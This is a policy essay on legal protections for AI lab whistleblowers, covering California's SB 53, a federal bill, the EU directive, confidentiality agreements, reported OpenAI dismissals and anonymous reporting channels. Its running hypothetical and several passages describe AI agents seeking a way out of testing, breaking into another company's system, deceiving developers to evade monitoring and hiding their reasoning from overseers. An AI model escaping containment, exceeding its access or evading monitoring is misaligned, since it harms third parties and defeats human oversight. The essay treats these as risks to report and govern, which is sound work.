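An employee acts in good faith if she honestly believes what she reports. To have reasonable cause, she also needs enough evidence for someone with her knowledge to have reached the same conclusion. Suppose she finds a new administrator account on a server and reports that an agent has taken over the server, but a colleague had created the account. She was wrong, but her belief was reasonable. If another employee reports a takeover because the model's answers struck him as sinister, he may be just as sincere, but only a good-faith standard would protect him.

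Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than a good-faith belief. She says that the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act and the federal AI bill require only good faith. LawAI disagrees about California, saying that reasonable cause is already the state's general standard and that lawyers usually consider it favourable to whistleblowers. Gitau and colleagues treat reasonable belief as best practice and read the federal bill as requiring it, as does Legal 500. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules under Dodd-Frank also require a reasonable belief, so Luskin seems mistaken about what is standard.

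She is more persuasive about what an employee must reasonably believe. Under SB 53, an employee who reports a catastrophic danger needs good grounds for thinking that the risk is foreseeable and material, that it could pass the casualty or damage threshold, and that a single incident could cause all the harm. Nobody can estimate these things well for a new model. An employee with strong evidence of a dangerous failure might therefore stay silent because they could not defend an estimate of 50 casualties.

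Under SB 53, large developers must run an anonymous internal channel that employees with safety duties may use if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects those employees only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. Lawmakers could protect internal reports made in good faith and keep the reasonable-cause standard for external ones. This would do employers little harm, because a mistaken internal report need not reach anyone outside the company.

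Employers have reason to worry about mistaken reports to the government, which can start an investigation and delay a release. An employee who expects to lose her job might also report something to make her dismissal look like retaliation. Gitau and colleagues, who support the federal bill, give these concerns little space. The reasonable-belief standard partly addresses mistaken reports by excluding those with no real evidence behind them. The concern about employees reporting to protect their jobs is harder to dismiss, because a company may keep a poor performer rather than risk a lawsuit it could lose.

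Protection should not depend on an employee's motives. An engineer who resents her manager may still hold accurate logs of an intrusion, and the regulator needs those logs. If her motives mattered, the company's lawyers could spend the case on her emails and old quarrels. The EU directive sets no test of motive and instead requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

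### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right, and the outcome of such a case may depend on who has to prove what.

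Under a demanding rule, an employee must show that the company would have kept her if she had not reported, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. California and the federal bill require her to show only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it probably played some part. Her employer must then show that it would have done the same without the report. California and the federal whistleblower laws that use the same test require the employer to show this by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above an even balance.

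Retaliation can be difficult to prove for someone who has lost access to her work email and cannot see what her managers wrote about her. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of her report, unless the company proves otherwise. California already has such a presumption in a separate law, SB 497. The EU directive sets no such time limit. If an employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer must justify what it did.

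A presumption of retaliation most helps honest employees whose employer has weak reasons for dismissing them, and opportunists whose employer keeps poor records. A developer that documents performance problems as they arise should be able to defend a genuine dismissal. It will have difficulty doing so if its first written complaint about an employee appears the week after her report.

### What a successful claim is worth

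AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, so an award based on salary alone can leave much of an employee's loss from retaliation uncovered. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The federal bill would award double back pay but does not specify whether unvested shares count, and there is little case law on the question. If an engineer on that median takes half her pay in shares and spends a year out of work, double back pay would be about $557,000 without the shares and $1.1 million with them. The smaller sum would replace a full year's pay, but not the shares from earlier grants that she would have received in later years.

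The engineer in the hypothetical case faces an expected loss of $75,000 on her unvested shares. If she has an even chance of winning and expects the court to replace the shares in full, that falls to $37,500. If she expects the court to ignore them, it stays at $75,000, though back pay might make up some of it. A law that explicitly covered equity would lower her expected loss even before she went to court.

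An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit in California can recover legal fees, but Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory damages. The employee may be able to recover those through claims under other California laws. LawAI expects such lawsuits to deter companies more than the official fine of up to $10,000. That maximum is 0.002% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the law treats a developer as large. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $5 million for a company of that size. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, so a manager who ordered it could go to prison.

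An award that arrives years later is of little use to some employees. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country long before a judge hears her case. The federal bill does not address this problem. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaints are pending. They also propose letting courts suspend a dismissal during the case, as California courts already can.

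### Going to the press

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who takes a concern to a journalist. If the federal bill had been law, it might have protected the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, but it would not have protected them for going to a newspaper when nothing changed.

The EU directive protects an employee who goes public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects her if she goes public immediately because she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it, for example because someone may destroy the evidence. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill, with an exception for classified information.

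The case for making employees try official channels first is stronger in AI than in many industries. If an employee is mistaken, a regulator can investigate the report quietly, but the company cannot recall a newspaper story. An accurate story might also teach others how to break into a system. But a rule that never protects public disclosure works only if officials act on the reports they receive. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, according to LawAI, so an employee there could report a catastrophic danger correctly and see nothing happen.

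### The engineer under each law

Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco. She reviews test results, so she probably counts as an employee with safety duties. Reporting the intrusion as a catastrophic danger would still be risky. An agent that looks for a way out and enters another company's system fits the kinds of conduct on SB 53's list, but she has evidence of only one break-in, and its effects are unknown. She would have to persuade a court that this evidence gave her reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

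She would be safer reporting a breach of law, if she can find one. SB 53 may not require her employer to report the intrusion, because nobody appears to have been harmed. That could change if the agent deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, because the act counts such deception as a critical safety incident when it materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the test was designed to provoke it. If her employer is a large developer that promised in its published framework to isolate dangerous tests, she could instead report that it broke that promise.

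To be protected under the federal bill, she would need to reasonably believe that the intrusion revealed a substantial and specific danger and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. She would not need safety duties or a casualty estimate. The draft report is good evidence of such a failure because it leaves out the agent's search for an exit. But the lawyers are still working on the draft, and the company could say that its response was still under way. If she waits for the final version, she will have a stronger claim but less time before the server deletes the logs.

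She would find retaliation easiest to prove if she worked in a Paris office, but she might struggle to show that her report concerned a breach of EU law, because the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may apply if the model is unreleased. Her report might still qualify under EU rules on data protection or network security, for instance if the other company's system held personal data. The directive normally gives an authority at least three months to act before she can go public, and the logs would be gone by then because they are kept for only ninety days. She could argue that this entitles her to go public sooner, though routine deletion is weaker grounds than a deliberate attempt to destroy evidence.

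None of the three laws clearly protects her if she calls the company whose system the agent entered. That company could check what the agent changed and save its logs, but it is neither her employer nor a public authority. To warn the company and stay protected, she would have to go through a regulator or persuade her own managers to contact it.

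## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and talking to outside evaluators

An employer can keep people quiet without dismissing them by having them sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to share its confidential information with outsiders. The engineer in the hypothetical case has signed one. If she breaks it, the company can sue her for damages or ask a judge to order her to stop talking. A law against retaliation may override the agreement when she reports to someone on the law's list of recipients, but the agreement still restricts what she can tell anyone else, including an outside evaluator.

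A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals nothing secret. A former employee who has signed only a non-disclosure agreement can still call her old employer reckless, but she can't describe the unpublished test that convinced her.

Many American employment contracts also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Hearings are normally closed, and decisions often stay unpublished. An employee can still win, but the colleagues her win would have reassured may never find out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act voids arbitration clauses for the whistleblowers it protects, and the federal AI bill would do the same for the reports it covers.

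### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company and never to reveal the promise itself. Vox reported that those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. OpenAI's equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff could usually turn it into cash only in sales the company organised. The company's documents let it exclude people from those sales.

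The engineer in the hypothetical case faced an expected loss of $75,000 on her unvested shares if she spoke. If her employer can also cancel $2 million of vested shares, her expected loss rises to $575,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. The New York Times later put the equity's value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

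Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, which the company had never carried out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

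In June 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

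The next month, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They said that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make legally protected disclosures. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) then asked Altman how the company treated whistleblowers. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns later that year.

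These changes made it safer to criticise OpenAI, but staff still had to keep its secrets. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes public posts that three employees wrote in 2026 while still at OpenAI. One was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and another put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The third estimated that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition to slow AI development made up 8% to 10% of the staff of frontier developers. Signing it did not require revealing any test results. All three lost their jobs that autumn, after OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information.

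### What trade-secret law permits

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's design, its training methods and its unpublished test results can all qualify. In the United States, someone who reveals a trade secret without permission can owe damages, which a court may triple if the breach was wilful and malicious. Stealing one is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

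The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for whistleblowers, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if three things are true:

- She makes the disclosure in confidence.
- She makes it to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
- Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

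She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue her, but cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees.

Under this immunity, the engineer could describe the test to a prosecutor, including technical details that her employer treats as secret, if she suspected that the agent's intrusion had broken a computer-crime law. She would not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

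The immunity does not help her if the danger is lawful. If she finds that a new model hides its intentions from testers, and no law forbids this, she has no suspected violation to report. California's SB 53 protects safety staff from punishment for telling the state's Attorney General about some catastrophic dangers that break no law, and it stops frontier developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. But the federal immunity does not mention these reports. A developer would probably struggle to win a trade-secret case over a report that California law specifically protects, but the employee would have to argue that this protection defeats the claim, instead of relying on a clear exemption.

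The immunity also does not excuse how an employee obtained her evidence. If she broke into a colleague's account to copy the logs, she could still be charged for the break-in. The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In 2016 the insurance company Unum sued an employee who had taken internal documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

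SEC Rule 21F-17 deals with contracts more directly. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break this rule without silencing anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC had found no case in which KBR had used the warning to stop someone. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had made some departing staff declare, before they could receive deferred pay, that they had filed no complaints with the government.

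The rule also applies to private companies, but it covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. The engineer could rely on the rule if her employer had told investors that it isolates dangerous tests and she had evidence that it does not.

Neither the immunity nor the SEC rule covers disclosures to an outside evaluator, which is a private organisation. An employee does not break trade secret law if her employer has agreed to the disclosure, so her legal position depends on what the employer authorised. The immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, and a lawyer might argue that this includes telling an evaluator who then informs a regulator, but relying on that reading would be a considerable risk for the employee.

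| Person she tells | Trade-secret immunity | Listed recipient under California's retaliation laws |
|---|---|---|
| Government official | Yes, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law | Yes, for breaches of law; for catastrophic dangers, the Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, for the same purpose | No |
| Manager with power to investigate | Rarely needed, because the secret stays inside the company | Yes |
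| Outside evaluator, with her employer's permission | Not needed | No |
| Outside evaluator, without permission | No | No |
| Journalist | No | No |

So even with permission, she has no clear protection from dismissal for what she tells an evaluator. She would do better to report the same concern to a manager as well, since that report may be protected.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

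Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, traces the dispute to the design of new models. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Redwood Research's then chief scientist drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with the Redwood researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

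On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused, and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named the Redwood researcher as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Redwood researcher, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything.

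OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to misconduct beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator, according to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

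All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand.

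The published evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but they are also a common security precaution, as Korbak points out, and once the messages are gone neither side can use them to prove much. OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons for not describing what it found, but without that description staff cannot tell what the three did wrong, and a cautious colleague might avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside evaluators. He has an interest in the dispute, but his claim is plausible whether or not the dismissals were fair.

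The case also resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

One of the three researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, has not come true so far. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised evaluators, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. California also sued OpenAI in November over what the state's Attorney General called a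 loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit could bring out internal documents, but it does not have to resolve the dismissals.

OpenAI has not published its investigation. As of December 2026, the public record does not show what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, which policies it thinks they broke, or what permission Balesni and Korbak had to speak to outsiders. It also does not show whether any of the three has started a legal claim. If they have to use arbitration, the evidence may never become public.

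If California law governs their employment, the researchers may have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI than on their contact with METR. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, and Balesni says he raised the proposal on model design with a board member and a senior executive. They would still have to show that these warnings concerned a danger or breach the law covers, and that the warnings contributed to the dismissals, before the burden of proof shifted to OpenAI.

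### What needs to stay secret

A developer has good reasons to keep some safety information secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Attackers can use details of an unpatched security flaw to break in. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same.

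The same records show whether the company is being careful. A list of unpatched flaws might reveal that managers had ignored one for six months, and a weapons test might show that the company released the model even though a safeguard had failed. Someone who reports these failures can often leave out the dangerous details. "The safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts, and managers knew before release" is enough to start an investigation without explaining how to build anything. The investigator will eventually need to see the test itself, but the public will not.

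Model design is harder to separate in this way. If the concern is that a new design hides a model's reasoning, an evaluator may have to know how the design works to judge whether monitoring will still catch misbehaviour. The same information would be very valuable to a rival. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that such overlaps have led to redactions and to disputes between developers and evaluators.

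Evaluators have made such promises of secrecy themselves. METR has written that it did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and that nobody should describe that work as an audit. A developer will share more with an evaluator that can protect what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes rules that let its researchers see only the transcripts they are authorised to read, and software controls on which programs can run on their computers. These precautions make a leak less likely, but they cannot stop a trusted person from deliberately passing on what she has read.

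### Ways to let staff speak to evaluators

The simplest remedy is for developers to write down what staff may tell evaluators. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for this in their letter, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Written rules protect honest staff from accidental breaches and make it harder for a company to invent a breach later, because it would have to name the rule the employee broke.

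OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for talking to outside evaluators. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. The rule is clear, but if the engineer in the hypothetical case worked under it and was not on the list, it would probably keep her quiet, because her employer would learn that she had contacted Apollo before she could explain why.

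Anthropic, by contrast, lets employees share information with certain outside evaluators unless the topic is excluded. It has given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that it encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, so employees have to remember three topics rather than a list of approved people. This arrangement is better for candour, although the ban on discussing architecture could still prevent the kind of warning that Balesni wanted OpenAI to hear. Developers could narrow that exclusion by letting a few evaluators see design details on a secure company computer, without the right to copy or publish them.

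An evaluator also needs a way to report what it hears. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something embarrassing. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm information and explain how that limits its conclusions.

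A direct line to the board gets around part of this problem. Transluce, another of the four evaluators, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information and that it may not publish results about models used only inside the company. The complete findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The directors can therefore read the unpublished findings with little risk to the company's secrets. But they may decide to do nothing, and their company benefits if the findings stay private. A line to a regulator would be a stronger check, because a regulator can act without the company's agreement. But it would put sensitive material on a government's computers, so the evaluator should first send only its conclusions and supply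 technical details if the regulator asks.

Lawmakers could go further and name safe recipients, to whom staff may always report a danger without breaking their contracts. The *Right to Warn* letter proposed the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If a statute named an approved evaluator, employees would no longer need their employer's permission to speak to it. The list would have to be short, since every recipient is another possible source of leaks, and each would need security good enough for the secrets it might receive. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive already lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A developer in Europe could appoint an evaluator, and the directive would then protect staff who used the channel to report a breach of the laws it lists.

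Making contract terms void against safety reports would remove the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract. SB 53 already does this for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the recipients it lists. To protect reports to outside evaluators, lawmakers would also have to change trade-secret law, because the company could otherwise sue under that instead. They would have to ban retaliation too, or the company could dismiss the employee. Even then, people may obey an unenforceable clause, because few consult a lawyer before deciding to stay silent. The SEC addresses this by fining companies merely for having the clause. An AI regulator with the same power could demand that developers remove such clauses and tell current and former staff in writing that they are free to report.

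## Receiving and following up reports: anonymity, recipients and rewards

Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case decides to report the intrusion without giving her name. She works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer, so she can probably use an anonymous channel that her employer must provide by law. Government offices in California, New York and Brussels also accept reports from AI staff. They differ in how well they can hide her identity, and some don't have to tell her what they did with her report.

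### The company's own channel

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to run a "reasonable internal process" through which staff with safety duties can anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act's transparency rules. Every month, the company must tell the person who reported how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

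These intervals are long, given that the engineer's employer keeps its logs for only ninety days. If she reports the day after a quarterly briefing, she will receive two or three updates before the directors hear of the intrusion, and by then the server may have deleted the evidence.

SB 53 doesn't specify who inside the company receives the report. LawAI points out that the company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. The act also doesn't require a confidentiality policy or forbid the company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify the author, especially if they open the channel only to safety staff, because fewer people could then have written the report.

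LawAI thinks a company that runs a bad reporting channel risks a fine of only $10,000, the same as for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's transparency rules.

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, so it was unclear whether SB 53 required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to provide a channel. A published policy, like the one OpenAI released in 2024, lets staff check who will receive a report before they need to make one. To judge whether a channel works, outsiders would also need to know how many reports the company received, how many it confirmed and how long it took to handle them, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of this.

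### Official recipients and support groups

SB 53 lets safety staff report catastrophic dangers to the whistleblower hotline run by California's Attorney General. The office must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. LawAI notes that the law sets no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality for these reports.

The Attorney General may also share safety staff's reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must first consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act does not list the risk of exposing the person who reported. This may be an oversight, because the act does protect employees' confidentiality in the annual summary of their reports that the Attorney General must produce from January 2027. It also exempts the reports from public-records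 requests, so the engineer's employer could not use such a request to obtain her report.

A report is of little use if the official who receives it doesn't understand it. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. California's Attorney General has since said that the office is hiring an AI expert.

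The European Union has a more specialised channel, an online reporting tool that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. The office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) states that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, reports back on what it has done.

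AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with anyone else. An engineer in California can also use the tool, but without the EU's protection from retaliation. AIWI advised on the tool's policies and says it cannot verify how well they work. Reporters could lose their anonymity by using the wrong form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which the same office runs for the general public, requires a name and contact details.

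On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). She did not name a company or an investigation. She probably meant the portal her office has run since October 2019, although Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, said the portal was opened for this purpose.

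The New York Attorney General's 2019 whistleblower portal requires Tor, software that hides a user's location by passing her traffic through several other computers. Each reporter receives a code that lets her return and exchange messages with the office, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. In a press release quoted in Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019), the office claimed to be the first US government agency to offer untraceable communication of this kind. The office did not say whether it would measure any rise in complaints, so the launch provides no evidence that the portal brings in reports that would not have come otherwise.

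The New York Attorney General's office can already enforce a state law on data security and seek civil remedies under the federal computer-crime statute, which might cover an AI agent's entry into another company's system. From January 2027 it can also enforce New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Its specialist AI unit is new, and The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported in late November that the office was still hiring lawyers for it.

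Support groups help people choose between these offices. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, and its experts can help the lawyers with technical questions. The engineer can contact AIWI anonymously. She should let her lawyer decide what the experts see, because trade-secret immunity may not cover what she tells them directly. A support group cannot inspect a server or order a company to keep its logs. Ganz and Koch, who runs such a group, also object that people's ability to report catastrophic risks shouldn't depend on charity.

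| Recipient | Who reads the report | Who may learn her name | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel under SB 53 | Whoever the company chooses, then officers and directors | Nobody, unless the company works it out | Monthly updates to her; quarterly briefing of officers and directors |
| California's Attorney General | The office's staff and any authority they refer it to | SB 53 sets no rule | Staff refer hotline calls for review |
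| European AI Office | Three designated staff | Others only with her consent | Replies within 7 and 14 working days, then feedback within 3 to 6 months |
| New York's Attorney General | The office's staff | Nobody, if she files anonymously | The office decides whether to investigate |
| Lawyer found through AIWI | The lawyer | The lawyer, once she hires one | Advice only |

### How anonymity fails in a small team

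The details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it, and encryption and Tor don't prevent this. Suppose eight people know that an agent under test entered another company's system. If an engineer reports only that this happened, any of the eight could have written the report. If she quotes a result that only three of them saw, the candidates drop to three, or to two if one of those three was on holiday that week.

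Her expected loss from speaking openly was $75,000. If her employer instead guesses at random among eight suspects, and treats the person it picks as it would have treated her, her expected loss falls to about $9,400. With three suspects, it falls to $25,000. Both figures are probably too low, because the company would not guess at random. If she has already asked her manager why the draft report omits the agent's search for a way out, she will be the first suspect. The company could also take all three suspects off the project.

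Anonymity protects an employee least when she reports internally, because the people who read her report are likely to know who saw which result. A regulator doesn't know this, and can use a detail in its investigation without repeating it to the company. So a confidential report to an official may protect her better than an anonymous one to her employer, if the official is careful about what to reveal.

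Two-way anonymous messaging lets a whistleblower start with a vague report and add details only when the official receiving it needs them. The official can ask which server holds the logs, for instance, and she can answer without giving her name. But each answer may narrow the list of suspects, and if she stops checking the inbox, the official has no other way to reach her. The official also can't check that she had access to what she describes, or question her under oath.

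She can also wait until more people know. If 40 people attend a review of the incident next month, a report sent afterwards has at least 40 possible authors instead of eight. But while she waits, the other company doesn't know it has anything to check, and the same agent may run again. A month's delay also uses a third of the time before the server deletes the logs. Even if she reports to the AI Office immediately, the logs may be gone by the time its feedback is due, so her first message should include the deletion date.

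Or she can leave out detail. "An agent under test reached an outside system this quarter" is much safer for her to send than a message that gives the date, the model and the victim. But the official then doesn't know which log to request, and the company may respond by describing a different, milder incident. The official will also find it harder to tell a true report from a rumour. The official could ask for the network logs of every test that quarter, which would also hide what prompted the request, but this takes far more work, as METR found with the 1.2 million files from OpenAI's message board.

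Anonymity can also weaken a whistleblower's legal position, because an employer accused of retaliation can reply that it did not know who wrote the report. Retaliation is easier to prove if she reports under her own name, although that also makes her easier to punish.

### Evidence from 30 known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied who reports wrongdoing and why. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 data fields.

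At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least ten also seemed to have a grudge. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case instead of relying on the whistleblower's own. Money played a part in eight cases and might have been the sole motive in only one, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. However, only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about what people do when a reward is available.

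Between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation, and six to nine lost their jobs unfairly. Before they spoke, at least 13 feared retaliation and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. If people in AI have similar doubts, a recipient who visibly follows up on reports may encourage about as many of them to come forward as one who promises protection.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker suggest that the rest may have been too distressed to think it through, and that famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous people. The second explanation is much stronger, because a list of known whistleblowers leaves out most people who reported anonymously and were never identified. Two of the four later lost their anonymity, but all four had given their information to journalists or WikiLeaks, so their cases provide no evidence about how well an official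 portal protects people.

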